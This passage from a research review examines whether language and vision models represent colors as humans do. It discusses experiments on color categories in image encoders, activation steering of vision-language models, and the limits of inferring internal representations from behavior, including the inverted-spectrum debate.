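Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three colors and another tries to pick it out. They used only rounds in which the listener chose correctly, so that the words and context together were enough to identify the color. They then trained a small network to predict the color's CIELAB coordinates from a language model's vector for the description. With each coordinate rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, the estimated ceiling was 0.70. None of the six models exceeded it, including three that had also learned from images. The ceiling is uncertain because the researchers used a classifier built on language-model vectors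 to estimate the remaining uncertainty. For tolerances below about 0.1, the ceiling is too loose to be very informative.

The theorem limits how much information anyone can get from a single message, although the title refers to learning language. The same limit would apply to a person with perfect color vision who read only the word "green", or to a model trained on billions of photographs if it received only that word. The result therefore doesn't show that a text-only model must know less than a sighted person about which colors are alike.

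How much uncertainty remains also depends on the words. "#006400" identifies a screen color exactly, so it leaves almost none. The theorem counts earlier conversation as context, and a model that can read that conversation has some of the missing information. The proof doesn't rule out a model learning the range of shades that people call "green", or that this range lies between yellow and blue.

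*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* uses models' similarity ratings to set a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. If a model trained only on text can reproduce part of the pattern in human judgments, text must contain at least enough information to produce that part. For color, the bound comes from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 was also trained on images.

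## How are colors arranged inside models trained on images?

Networks trained only on images arrange colors much as people do, and some also place the boundaries between colors roughly where people do. Networks trained on captions as well often match human color names better, but they also tend to be trained on far more images. No one appears to have compared large networks that differ only in whether they learned from language, so it is unclear how much language contributes.

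Unlike a text-only model, a network trained only on images receives visual input but no color names. If it divides colors where people do, those divisions don't have to come from words. Vision-language models learn from both images and text, and their vision encoders have often been trained on captioned images before being connected to a language model.

### What images alone provide

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, then rebuilds the image from them. It needs no labels or captions, because the correct output is the image itself. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders that describe each small area of an image with three numbers (*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, 2026). One number came to control brightness, and the other two came to control opposing colors, roughly red against green and blue against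 yellow.

CIELAB has the same three axes, and the early stages of human color vision have similar ones. This is probably because the eye's three types of cone respond similarly to natural scenes, which makes their signals highly redundant. Removing the redundancy leaves one axis for brightness and two for color, so any system that compresses photographs efficiently should end up with similar axes. Santamaria and colleagues also found these axes in the autoencoders of five image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX. In those autoencoders, the color information was spread over more numbers, which also encoded some of the image's texture.

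Image generators don't always use these axes well. When asked for standard web colors by number, FLUX produced the right color only 6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers pushed the compressed image along its color axes toward the target. The autoencoder could already represent the colors, so most of the difficulty was in translating the prompt into the right color.

A model can have the right axes without having human-like distances between colors, and the evidence on distances is mixed. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020), a network trained to recognize surface colors under changing light came to arrange Munsell colors much as CIELAB does, most closely near its output. But Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, found large differences between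 networks' color similarities and people's. The training task has a large effect on color categories, so it may explain some of this disagreement.

### Finding the odd color out

*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) used a task without words, because a vision-only network can't name colors. A linear probe first learned to find the odd one out among four images of the same shape, three in one color and one in another. In the test, two images had the color being tested, such as teal, and the other two had the typical colors of two categories, such as green and blue. If the probe picked the blue image, Akbarinia took this to mean that the network grouped teal with green. Akbarinia repeated the test for every pair of eight categories (the eleven English ones without black, white and gray) and for 2,904 shapes.

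The human names came from studies by Berlin and Kay and by Sturges and Whitfield, which together cover 209 chips for these categories. CLIP could also take a verbal version of the test, in which it chose the best of eight captions such as "This is a red shape".

| Network or formula | Chips named as people name them |
|---|---|
| straight-line distance in RGB | 68% |
| object recognition, weaker of two networks | 68% |
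| object recognition, better of two networks | 76% |
| CLIP, vision layers only | 89% |
| CLIP, choosing captions | 95% |

Akbarinia concludes from these results and a further experiment on training tasks that vision alone accounts for about 80% of human color categories and language accounts for the rest.

The figure for vision needs some caution because the test supplies the typical color of each human category. A network only has to divide the other colors among these eight centers, rather than form eight categories of its own, and plain RGB distance does that as well as one of the object-recognition networks. Akbarinia replies that the RGB score dropped to about a third when only confident answers counted, while the networks' scores hardly changed. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* avoids the problem by varying both the available colors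 and the color to be matched. According to Akbarinia, that study found human color boundaries in a network that had learned to recognize objects without any language.

The figure for language is harder to defend because CLIP learned from about 400 million images and the object-recognition networks from about 1.5 million. CLIP's advantage could come from the extra images, the captions or both.

One detail does look like an effect of language. When Akbarinia applied the test to a picture of a rainbow, the middle layers of one network put nearly all the pinks in the purple category, while the language component separated pink from purple. Almost all the languages in the World Color Survey lack a separate word for pink, so a network might well need English captions to learn this boundary.

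Akbarinia also compared how consistently each network assigned a color to one category with how consistently British and German adults name colors. The correlation was 0.35 for the object-recognition networks, up to 0.63 for CLIP's vision layers and 0.65 for its language layers. CLIP's results are close to the correlation of 0.67 between British and German speakers.

### The same images, different tasks

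Akbarinia's other experiment is better controlled because its 24 networks have the same design and were trained on the same roughly four million images, mostly of indoor scenes. The networks differed only in the task they were trained to do, so the task must explain the differences in their color categories.

The best network matched people on 82% of the chips and the worst on 16%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight categories. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes did best. Those trained on depth and three-dimensional shape did moderately well, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise or rebuilding the image, did badly. A network trained to find the edges of solid objects had human-like color categories, while one trained to find edges in the flat image did not.

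Language has some influence on networks that classify objects, because people chose the object categories in their training data. Depth estimation doesn't use such categories, so the moderately human-like color categories in a network trained to estimate depth are good evidence that vision can produce much of the pattern without words. However, the objection about supplied category centers applies here too.

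It is unclear why some tasks favor color categories, but Akbarinia suggests that categories may help to separate objects from their background. The networks with poor categories may differ from people less than their scores suggest, because the test counts only the winning category for each chip. The patterns of near-wins were often similar across CLIP and the object-recognition networks even where the winners differed, though the networks with two-dimensional tasks were an exception.

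### Eighty-six graded categories

Human color categories blend into each other, and a test that gives each chip one name misses this. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven vision encoders with COLIBRI, a color-naming model that their group had fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI gives every color a degree of membership in each of 86 categories, most of which combine a hue, a saturation level and an intensity level.

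A color's degree of membership in a combined category, such as dark orange, is the product of its degrees of membership in dark and in orange. Suppose a strongly saturated color is 0.6 orange and 0.4 red, and halfway between dark and medium (0.5 each). It then belongs to dark orange and medium orange at 0.3 each, and to dark red and medium red at 0.2 each. Two colors are similar if they belong to the same categories to similar degrees.

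The researchers showed the encoders the 330 survey chips, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres, and used RSA to compare the encoders' distances with COLIBRI's. Colors that look alike usually share a name, so some agreement would come from appearance alone. To remove it, they calculated a partial correlation:

p = (r_mf − r_ml r_fl) / √((1 − r_ml²)(1 − r_fl²))

Here r_mf is the correlation between the encoder and COLIBRI, r_ml the correlation between the encoder and CIELAB distance (measured by CIEDE2000), and r_fl the correlation between COLIBRI and CIELAB distance. The result estimates how well the encoder agrees with COLIBRI after controlling for CIELAB distance.

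The table shows the results for seven of the eleven encoders on the shaded spheres. The adjusted Rand index measures how well groups formed from each encoder's vectors match COLIBRI's main categories.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Adjusted Rand index | Correlation with COLIBRI | After removing CIELAB distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | images with parts hidden | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
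| MAE-base | images with parts hidden | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2-base | images alone | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-B | images and captions | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B | images and object labels | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| SigLIP-2 | images and captions | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP | images and captions | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

The two leaders are masked autoencoders (MAE), which are trained on images with some areas hidden and learn to fill in the missing pixels, without labels or captions. The gap between 0.47 and the best other encoder's 0.28 is well outside the margin of error. The MAEs also led on flat patches, but the encoders' scores for whole categories hardly differ. If the graded measure is sound, the most human-like color structure in this group developed without any language.

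### Is the reference too close to the pixels?

COLIBRI's category limits come from people, but it calculates a color's membership in each category from hue, saturation and intensity, which are a simple transformation of RGB. Intensity is the average of the three RGB values, so pure green and pure blue have the same intensity, although their CIELAB lightness values are 88 and 32. An encoder that stores average pixel values would also give the two colors the same intensity. Removing the effect of CIELAB distance wouldn't remove this match with COLIBRI, because CIELAB gives the two colors different lightness.

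Masked autoencoders (MAEs) are the most likely to benefit, since they are trained to reproduce pixels. Igali and Shamoi suggest that this task preserves low-level detail such as color, and their layer-by-layer results are consistent with this. In the encoders that learned from captions, agreement with COLIBRI was already high in the first vectors, which are little more than weighted sums of pixel values, and it fell in later layers. Only the MAEs kept their agreement through to the output. They may have preserved the pixel values rather than developed human categories.

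The researchers could help settle this by scoring the raw RGB values as if they were a twelfth encoder, and by removing distances in hue, saturation and intensity along with CIELAB distance. If the MAEs still scored highest, the case for human-like categories would be much stronger.

Another drawback of the partial correlation is that it can be higher for an encoder that agrees less with perceived distance. Suppose two encoders both correlate with COLIBRI at 0.6, and COLIBRI correlates with CIELAB distance at 0.7. If one encoder correlates with CIELAB distance at 0.5, its partial correlation is 0.40. If the other correlates with it at 0.7, its partial correlation is 0.22. The published table doesn't include the encoders' correlations with CIELAB distance, but they can be calculated for any assumed value of r_fl. If r_fl is 0.7, they would be about 0.57 for MAE-large and 0.66 for OpenCLIP,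 so OpenCLIP would match perceived distances better even though it is at the bottom of the table and MAE-large is at the top.

CIEDE2000 doesn't fully match the distances people perceive between colors, as *Deep Pursuit of Perceptually Uniform Colour Space* notes and Kawakita and colleagues' ratings showed. Some perceived similarity therefore also remains after the correction, and it may partly reflect color geometry that the formula misses.

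The MAE result is also hard to reconcile with Akbarinia's finding that networks trained to rebuild images had some of the least human-like categories. Filling in hidden areas is harder than rebuilding a visible image, and the network designs differ, so both results could be right. But one would also expect this contrast if MAEs do well mainly because COLIBRI is close to the pixels.

### CLIP's strengths and faults

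Results for CLIP depend heavily on the test. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, by Engy Ehab and colleagues, summarizes a 2025 study in which Wickramanayaka and Oizumi found that only CLIP models matched people's similarity ratings in fine detail. But in Igali and Shamoi's test, the two CLIP models ranked seventh and eighth of the eleven encoders once CIELAB distance was removed. The other encoders that learned from captions ranged from third (SigLIP-2) to last (OpenCLIP).

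Much of this difference may come from what each study compared the networks with. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used people's direct judgments of color similarity, and measured the match with correlation and unlabelled matching. Igali and Shamoi used a color-naming formula and subtracted most of the effect of similarity. CLIP could be the best match for how alike colors look and still score poorly after that subtraction.

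CLIP-like encoders are also sensitive to how researchers present a color. CLIP-B's correlation with COLIBRI was 0.56 for shaded spheres but 0.40 for flat patches, while the MAEs' scores barely changed. Most color experiments use flat patches, so they may underestimate what CLIP-like encoders can do with ordinary photographs.

Caption-trained encoders also represent the color of the background less well than that of the main object. Igali and Shamoi trained linear probes to read both colors from the encoders' vectors for nearly 8,000 photographs. For caption-trained encoders, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. For the MAEs, the gap was at most two points. The reason may be that captions mention a red car more often than the gray road under it. This suggests that language affects which colors an encoder represents well, whether or not it also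 affects color categories.

Ehab and colleagues tested more than 50 encoders on much finer differences, using colors close to the limit of what people can tell apart. They found that OpenCLIP's vectors changed gradually around each color, which blurred subtle distinctions. Encoders trained on images without labels generally kept sharper distinctions. An encoder can arrange colors correctly overall and still be poor at fine differences.

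Their scores are hard to interpret, however. Around each of 18 reference colors, the researchers sampled 500 colors, half of which people can't distinguish from the reference according to CIEDE2000. They then took the 250 colors whose vectors were closest to the reference's, and divided the number of colors in both sets by the number in either. The best encoder scored about 0.22. But 250 colors chosen at random from the 500 would include about 125 that people can't distinguish from the reference, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33. It is unlikely that every encoder does worse than random choice, so the published description probably leaves something out. Until that is cleared up, the scores are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that all the encoders are far from human, or for its ranking of them.

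### A ring of hues with the greens bunched together

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied three open vision-language models: Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters), InternVL2.5 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). They took vectors from the point where image information enters the language model. To get a "concept vector" for a color, they averaged the vectors for images containing it, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1.

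They did this for 100 hues equally spaced around the HSV circle. In each model, the vectors formed a closed loop in hue order, but the loop was uneven, with the greens bunched tightly together. The three models had nearly the same similarity patterns, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

Savietto and colleagues compare the bunching to categorical perception, in which people find two colors more alike if they belong to the same category and more different if they don't. When they discuss the loop, they attribute its shape to the language model, which has to describe a continuous range of hues in separate words. In their conclusion, however, they leave open whether the language model causes the shape.

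The caution is justified, because equal steps in HSV don't look equal. At full saturation and brightness, the 40° of hue from a yellowish green (85, 255, 0) to a bluish green (0, 255, 85) cover about 20 CIELAB units, while the 40° from a reddish orange (255, 85, 0) to yellow (255, 255, 0) cover about 95. A network that matched CIELAB perfectly would place the greens close together too, even if it had never processed a word. The close agreement among the three models doesn't rule out this explanation, since they all received the same unevenly spaced hues.

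To show categorical perception, the researchers would need to find that greens are closer together in the models than they look to people. They could repeat the measurement with hues spaced by human similarity ratings, or divide each distance in the model by the perceived distance. If the results were still smaller within "green" and larger at its boundaries, HSV could no longer explain the pattern.

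### Changing the color a model reports

Savietto and colleagues also tested whether the models use these vectors. They edited a model's activations while it processed a photograph and then asked it for the color of the object, a method called steering. To turn red into blue, they changed the vector h for each small square of the image as follows:

h′ = h − (h·v_red) v_red + (h·v_red) v_blue

The dot product h·v_red measures how much of the red concept vector is in h. If it is 5, the edit replaces 5 units of red with 5 units of blue. The edit doesn't change squares with no red, and it keeps most of the information about shape and position.

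The test used 60 photographs, ten for each of six colors, and the researchers tried to change each color to each of the other five. They considered only cases where the model had named the original color correctly. One method took the color vectors from averages, as described above. Another used the weights of linear probes trained to detect each color.

| Source of the color vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
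|---|---|---|---|
| averages | 85% | 88% | 96% |
| linear probes | 4% | 61% | 4% |

When the edit used averages, it changed the model's answer to the new color in 85 to 96% of attempts. In one case, Qwen described a red rose as blue. The averages came from simple drawings with a single shade for each color, yet they worked on photographs with natural lighting and many shades. The same method worked at most 26% of the time with shapes, so averaging alone doesn't explain the success with color.

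The probes detected the six colors with at least 99.6% accuracy, but their vectors hardly changed the answers of Qwen or Gemma. A direction that separates red from other colors perfectly may not be the one the rest of the model uses. The directions that probes find in text-only models may also have this problem.

The steering experiments show that the vectors for six distinct colors affect the models' answers. They don't test the finer arrangement of the 100 hues or show that the bunched greens affect behavior.

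### Similarity and confidence

In another experiment, the models saw four to twelve colored squares marked with letters, followed by a single target color, and had to say which square was most similar to it. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the difference between the score of its chosen letter and the average score of the others. They then tried to predict this confidence from how much more similar the chosen color was to the target than the other colors were, using either hue distance in HSV or the similarity of the concept vectors.

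| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, predicted from hue distance (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Confidence, predicted from concept vectors (correlation) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Choice, predicted from hue distance (share correct) | 72% | 72% | 67% |
| Choice, predicted from concept vectors (share correct) | 75% | 71% | 70% |

The concept vectors predict the model's confidence clearly better than hue distance does, but they predict its choice only about as well. This may be because both measures usually predict the same choice when one square is much closer to the target than the rest, while the model's confidence also depends on how the other squares compare.

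Savietto and colleagues treat HSV distance as a measure of perceived similarity, but colors separated by equal HSV distances don't look equally similar to people. Two greens 40° apart in hue look far more alike than an orange and a yellow 40° apart, so a model with human-like color vision would be less confident when choosing between the greens. The concept vectors would reflect this, but HSV distance would not. CIELAB distance or human ratings would be a fairer comparison, and might predict confidence as well as the concept vectors do.

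The same kind of similarity is also correlated with mistakes. When the models had to say whether a particular shape, such as a purple heart, was present among up to 40 colored shapes, they made more errors if the other shapes' vectors resembled the target's. The correlations between similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.69 to −0.97. They are strong partly because the researchers grouped the trials by similarity before calculating them, which averages out much of the noise. Purple stars and blue hearts would also confuse people looking for a purple heart, so the result shows that the vectors capture a real source of difficulty, but not that the models have human color categories.

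### How much does language add?

Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, come closest to addressing this question directly. They compared 21 networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and language, by measuring how sharply the activations changed between neighboring hues around a color circle. They report that language made the networks agree on their color categories sooner and sharpened faint categories that the image-only networks already had, but did not create new ones.

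This would reconcile many of the other results. Vision-only networks would have the beginnings of human categories, and captions would strengthen the ones that people name. But Gokan and Shapiro have published only a conference abstract, without figures. They also took their hues from CIELUV, a color space uneven enough to produce false categories in Garside and colleagues' study of monkeys. That unevenness could explain some categories that all the networks share, such as those around cyan, magenta and yellow in the first layer. It is less likely to explain a difference between networks with and without language, because both groups received the same hues.

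The larger problem is that networks trained with language usually differ from those trained without it in other ways too. CLIP was trained on more images than the object-recognition networks. Igali and Shamoi's encoders vary in training data, size and method, so the researchers describe their result as an association with the type of training. Savietto and colleagues had no vision-only network for comparison. Akbarinia's 24 networks show that a controlled comparison is possible, but none learned from captions.

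The models also get language from different sources. A caption may contain "red", an object label may distinguish lemons from limes without naming a color, and a vision-language model includes a language model trained on text. An experiment could separate these influences by training copies of one network on the same photographs with full captions, with captions that omit color words, and with no captions. If omitting the color words removed most of CLIP's advantage, color names would be responsible for that part of it.

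Training networks on captions in different languages would be an even better test. The human names for the chips in Akbarinia's main test were all English, so a match could reflect either a universal tendency or the English captions. If language shapes a network's color categories, a network trained on the same photographs with Russian captions should separate *siniy* from *goluboy* more sharply than one trained with English captions. A similar effect appeared in Tomasello and colleagues' small simulation with two shades of blue.

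## What does agreement in behavior show about internal representations?

If a model answers questions about color as people do, it has the information needed to do so. It may still arrange colors very differently internally, because different arrangements can produce identical answers. Behavior rules out many possible arrangements, and larger and more varied tests rule out more.

GPT-4 rates the similarity of colors much as people do, but this alone doesn't imply that it represents colors much as people do. An example with only two numbers per color is enough to show why.

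### Identical answers from different distances

Suppose a model represents each color as a vector of its redness and yellowness. Red is (1, 0), yellow is (0, 1) and orange is (1, 1). The model's later layers turn a color's vector z into an answer by multiplying it by a table of weights, W, a step called a linear readout.

A second model stretches every vector with the matrix A = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first number by 10 and leaves the second alone. Its readout is WA⁻¹, which undoes the stretching before applying the original weights. The answers are then the same for every color:

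(WA⁻¹)(Az) = Wz

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| yellow | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| orange | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| distance from orange to red | 1 | 1 |
| distance from orange to yellow | 1 | 10 |
| distance from red to yellow | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| answer to "how red is orange?" | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

Orange is equally far from red and yellow in the first model, but ten times closer to red than to yellow in the second. RSA gives a correlation of only 0.50 between the two sets of distances, even though the models would answer every question about these colors the same way.

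Similarity ratings wouldn't distinguish the two models. If the second model undoes the stretching before it compares two colors, it will also rate orange as equally similar to red and yellow. The same would be true with any other invertible matrix, so infinitely many internal arrangements can produce the same answers. Rotations keep all the distances between colors the same, but most other invertible matrices change them.

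The two models share the distances after the readout. Behavior is therefore much stronger evidence about the arrangement a model eventually computes than about the arrangement at any particular layer. The algebra doesn't carry over exactly to language models, which are nonlinear and have dozens of layers, but more layers also mean more places where one step can compensate for another.

### How much freedom a network has

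Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the extent of this freedom in the simplest networks that have an internal representation. These networks multiply the input by one table of weights to get a hidden vector, then multiply that vector by another table to get the output. The researchers derived formulas for every pair of tables that solves a given task as well as possible.

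In one example, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found weights that gave the right outputs but arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant when plotted as points.

They then moved pairs of networks at random among the perfect solutions and tracked the RSA correlation between them. For unconstrained solutions, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. It stayed constant for two constrained kinds of solution. One keeps all the weights as small as possible, and the other keeps the hidden activations and readout weights small. Each kind allows only one pattern of similarities, but the two patterns differ, so two networks, one of each kind, can compute the same function and still fall short of a perfect RSA score.

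The researchers did something similar with a nonlinear network that had 1,024 hidden units and was trained to recognize handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

These elephants show that arbitrary arrangements are possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The digit network's representation reflected its task until the researchers altered it. According to Braun and colleagues, robustness to noise in the weights keeps trained networks from using arbitrary arrangements, while accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. For suitably scaled weight noise, the expected error rises with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights.

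In the color example, with one output for redness and one for yellowness, that sum is 6 for the first model and about 203 for the stretched model. The stretched model gives the same answers but is far more fragile. The lowest possible sum is about 5.5, and the arrangement that produces it again places orange equally far from red and yellow.

This gives some reason to expect orderly representations in real models, since training often favors small weights. But the order comes from the task, which for a language model is predicting the next word, so colors that look alike will end up close together only as far as that helps prediction.

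### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often compare models with people by fitting a matrix like A, which transforms a network's vectors linearly to best predict human judgments. They then rank networks by how accurate the predictions are on new items. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested whether such a ranking identifies the right network.

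Their human data were 4.5 million judgments about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. The researchers fitted a transformation to each of 20 vision networks to make it imitate these choices. They also adjusted the randomness of each network's answers to match human inconsistency, since one person's choice agrees with the majority of other people's only 67.8% of the time.

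The researchers then replaced the people's answers with artificial ones from one of the 20 networks. They fitted all 20 networks, including the one that produced the answers, to this artificial data from scratch. If the method works, the network that produced the answers should predict them best. They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size, using each network as the source in turn.

With a few thousand trials, the network that had produced the answers was the best predictor of them less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. That rose to less than half the time with 100,000 trials and less than 80% with 4.2 million. The errors were also uneven across networks. One version of CLIP repeatedly ranked first at predicting other networks' answers, and four networks ranked worse than second on average at predicting their own.

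Cutting every network down to 500 dimensions didn't help, so the errors weren't caused by large networks having more numbers to fit. They were linked instead to how much the fitting had changed a network's original distances. When a network needed a lot of reshaping to imitate people, other networks could often predict the resulting answers better than it could.

Less flexible fitting made it easier to identify the right network but predicted human judgments less accurately. With the most flexible fitting, several networks came close to the human ceiling on the real data, and none was significantly better than all the others. Avitan and Golan point out that real comparisons are even harder because the human mind, which produced the answers, is not among the candidates.

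Of the color evidence, this result affects linear probes most, because a probe is itself a fitted transformation. Nobody fitted GPT-4's color ratings to people's after the fact, so they are better evidence. But GPT-4 learned from a lot of human writing, and its later layers may have learned to do what the fitted matrix does in these experiments, which is to turn an unfamiliar arrangement into familiar answers.

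### The case for the inference

One argument for the inference rests on the amount of data. The 93 colors in Kawakita and colleagues' experiment make 4,278 pairs to rate. Placing 93 points in a three-dimensional space takes 279 numbers, or 273 if the position and orientation of the whole arrangement don't matter, so there are almost 16 ratings for each number. A model is very unlikely to get thousands of related ratings roughly right by luck, and GPT-4's ratings were close enough to people's for unlabelled matching to identify most of the colors.

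Agreement in behavior is stronger evidence of a human-like internal representation when it holds across different kinds of input. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, GPT-4's ratings were fairly close to people's for hex codes, color names and colored squares. GPT-4 could use a separate shortcut for each, such as arithmetic for the hex codes, but all the shortcuts would have to produce similar, human-like ratings. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 uses a single internal arrangement of colors for all three. This explanation is incomplete, since the match was much weaker when GPT-4 had only people's loose descriptions of the colors.

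*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) makes a related argument about brains. Researchers can learn how color experiences relate to one another only from what people report. If some pattern of brain activity mirrors those relations, it must also shape the reports in a way that preserves them. Otherwise, researchers could not use the reports to learn about that pattern. The same reasoning applies to a model. Something inside it must produce the structure in its ratings.

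Paßler and Doerig add that a matching structure isn't enough unless later processing uses it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Churchill had no part in producing the trail, and changing it wouldn't affect him. A layer whose distances match human ratings could be like the trail if no later layer uses those distances.

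Their emphasis on use also suggests a reply to the stretching example. The distances in the two models are identical once they are weighted the way each model's readout weights them. This reply justifies a weaker version of the inference, that the model has human-like color structure in a form its later layers can use. But RSA and CKA normally compare the unweighted distances at a layer, and behavior doesn't determine those.

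### Are relations all there is to share?

Some philosophers and scientists, known as structuralists about perception, hold that an experience of blue can be characterized only by its relations to other experiences, such as being more like purple than like orange. If they are right, a model that had all these relations would have everything about color that two minds can share.

The "qualia structure" approach, which includes the work of Kawakita and colleagues, is partly motivated by the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from the mathematical field of category theory. Roughly, the lemma is that an object's relations to other objects, taken together, fully characterize it. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) discuss the approach from the perspective of a different theory, in which each experience also has a structure of its own. They regard matching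 relations as necessary for two experiences to be identical, but not as direct evidence that the experiences are identical.

The comparison with the theorem also requires more than any rating experiment can supply, because the theorem concerns all of an object's relations, while a table of ratings contains one number for each pair of colors. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) argues that color experience depends on relations outside the color space as well as inside it. For example, red may be linked to blood, heat and ripe fruit, and two systems could agree on the similarity of every pair of colors but differ on these links. GPT-4's associations between colors and concepts also resemble people's, though imperfectly, so a structuralist would have some evidence beyond similarity ratings.

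Even in people, similarity ratings can't be tied to one level of processing, let alone to conscious experience. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, note that models of basic, early color signals can account well for maps built from these ratings. The cones, the pathways from the eye and the cortex all carry color information, and a difference at any of these stages could change the ratings.

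Differences between ratings can also mislead. Bosten and Franklin reanalyzed a study that had reported small changes in color similarity between childhood and adulthood. They simulated children's ratings by adding noise to adults' ratings. They replaced 20% of the answers with random ones for three-year-olds and 5% for twelve-year-olds, and added more scatter for younger ages. This reproduced the reported changes. The scale had only four points, so noise could easily raise the average rating of a pair near the bottom but could hardly lower it. For the same reason, a weaker language model's ratings could differ more from people's than a stronger model's do, even if its underlying color structure were just as human-like.

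### The inverted spectrum

The classic objection to relying on relations goes back to the philosopher John Locke, who imagined in 1689 that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both people would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so neither would notice the difference. Modern versions turn one person's hue circle halfway around, swapping red with green and blue with yellow. If the circle were perfectly even, every similarity judgment would stay the same.

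A comparison that pairs one person's red with another's red can't detect such an inversion, because, as Kawakita and colleagues observe, it rules the possibility out in advance. Matching without labels can detect some inversions, but only because human color space is uneven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* lists several irregularities:

- The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid reds and blues.
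- People can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green.
- Dark yellow looks like a different color, brown, while dark blue still looks blue.
- Pale bluish red turns into pink, but pale greenish yellow looks much like the vivid version.
- Red seems warm and blue seems cool, perhaps for reasons other than learned associations.

These irregularities would reveal Locke's violet-and-marigold person if her vision were otherwise normal. She would judge the most vivid shades she calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid ones she calls "yellow". Unlabelled matching would tend to pair her yellow with other people's blue. Matches between groups of people with typical color vision don't show this pattern, so inversion can't be the norm. But those matches use group averages, which could hide an occasional person with inverted colors.

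The psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three inversions that are harder to exclude because they avoid the problem of light yellows. One exchanges only red and green, another exchanges blue with yellow and black with white, and the third makes all of these exchanges at once. The other irregularities count against these inversions too, but the differences in behavior might be tiny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, philosophers call an inversion "detectable" if it would make any difference to behavior in principle, even if no one could find that difference in practice.

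Defenders of the thought experiment reply that the details of human vision don't matter. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker suggested considering someone who sees only in black, white and gray, a case where the reversal is obvious. Ned Block argued that the objection stands even if human colors can't be inverted, as long as creatures with a perfectly symmetrical color space could exist. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon deny that such creatures could exist, because they think any possible color space must be asymmetrical.

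Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, rejects the shared assumption that experiences can differ in intrinsic quality while having exactly the same relations to one another. He argues that nobody can coherently describe such a case, so it isn't logically possible. If he is right, a complete match in relations would guarantee a match in quality. Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, identifies this assumption as a requirement for spectrum inversion. The irregularities in human color space weaken Locke's example by showing that the space has few or no exact symmetries, but they don't refute the assumption.

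Inversion is mostly harmless to claims about a model's representations. If a copy of a model swapped the internal codes for red and green but kept all the distances between colors, RSA would correctly count it as identical to the original, because color similarity doesn't depend on which activations represent red. But similarity relations can't settle whether a model experiences color at all. The philosopher Keith Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that although language models can produce color similarities that match those of people with normal vision, it doesn't follow that they have conscious color experiences.

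### Two results from different models

GPT-4's color ratings match people's well, while the distances inside text-only models match CIELAB only weakly. But these results differ in almost every respect, so they may not show the kind of split that the stretching example illustrates.

| | Match in behavior | Match inside models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, also trained on images | open text-only models, 2 to 9 billion parameters |
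| Input | hex codes for 93 colors | mostly descriptions, such as "dark green" |
| Compared with | people's similarity ratings | CIELAB distances |
| Measure | correlation and unlabelled matching | CKA |

Any of these differences could explain the gap. The small models might give poor ratings if asked, in which case their behavior and their representations would agree. GPT-4's activations might match human ratings closely, but outside researchers can't check because OpenAI hasn't released the weights. Singh and Chopra's comparison of small open models' vectors with human ratings narrows the gap a little, but the models' own answers were descriptions, which can't be compared pair by pair with similarity ratings.

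To show that a model's ratings can match people's when its internal distances don't, researchers would need ratings and activations from the same model, for the same colors, and would have to compare both to the same human data. If the ratings matched and no layer's distances did, the readout argument would explain how that was possible. Until researchers make that comparison, neither GPT-4's ratings nor the weak internal match is a reason to doubt the other.

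### From shared information to shared mechanism

"The model represents color as people do" can mean several things, and behavior supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What it means | Can behavior establish it? | Evidence for color |
|---|---|---|---|
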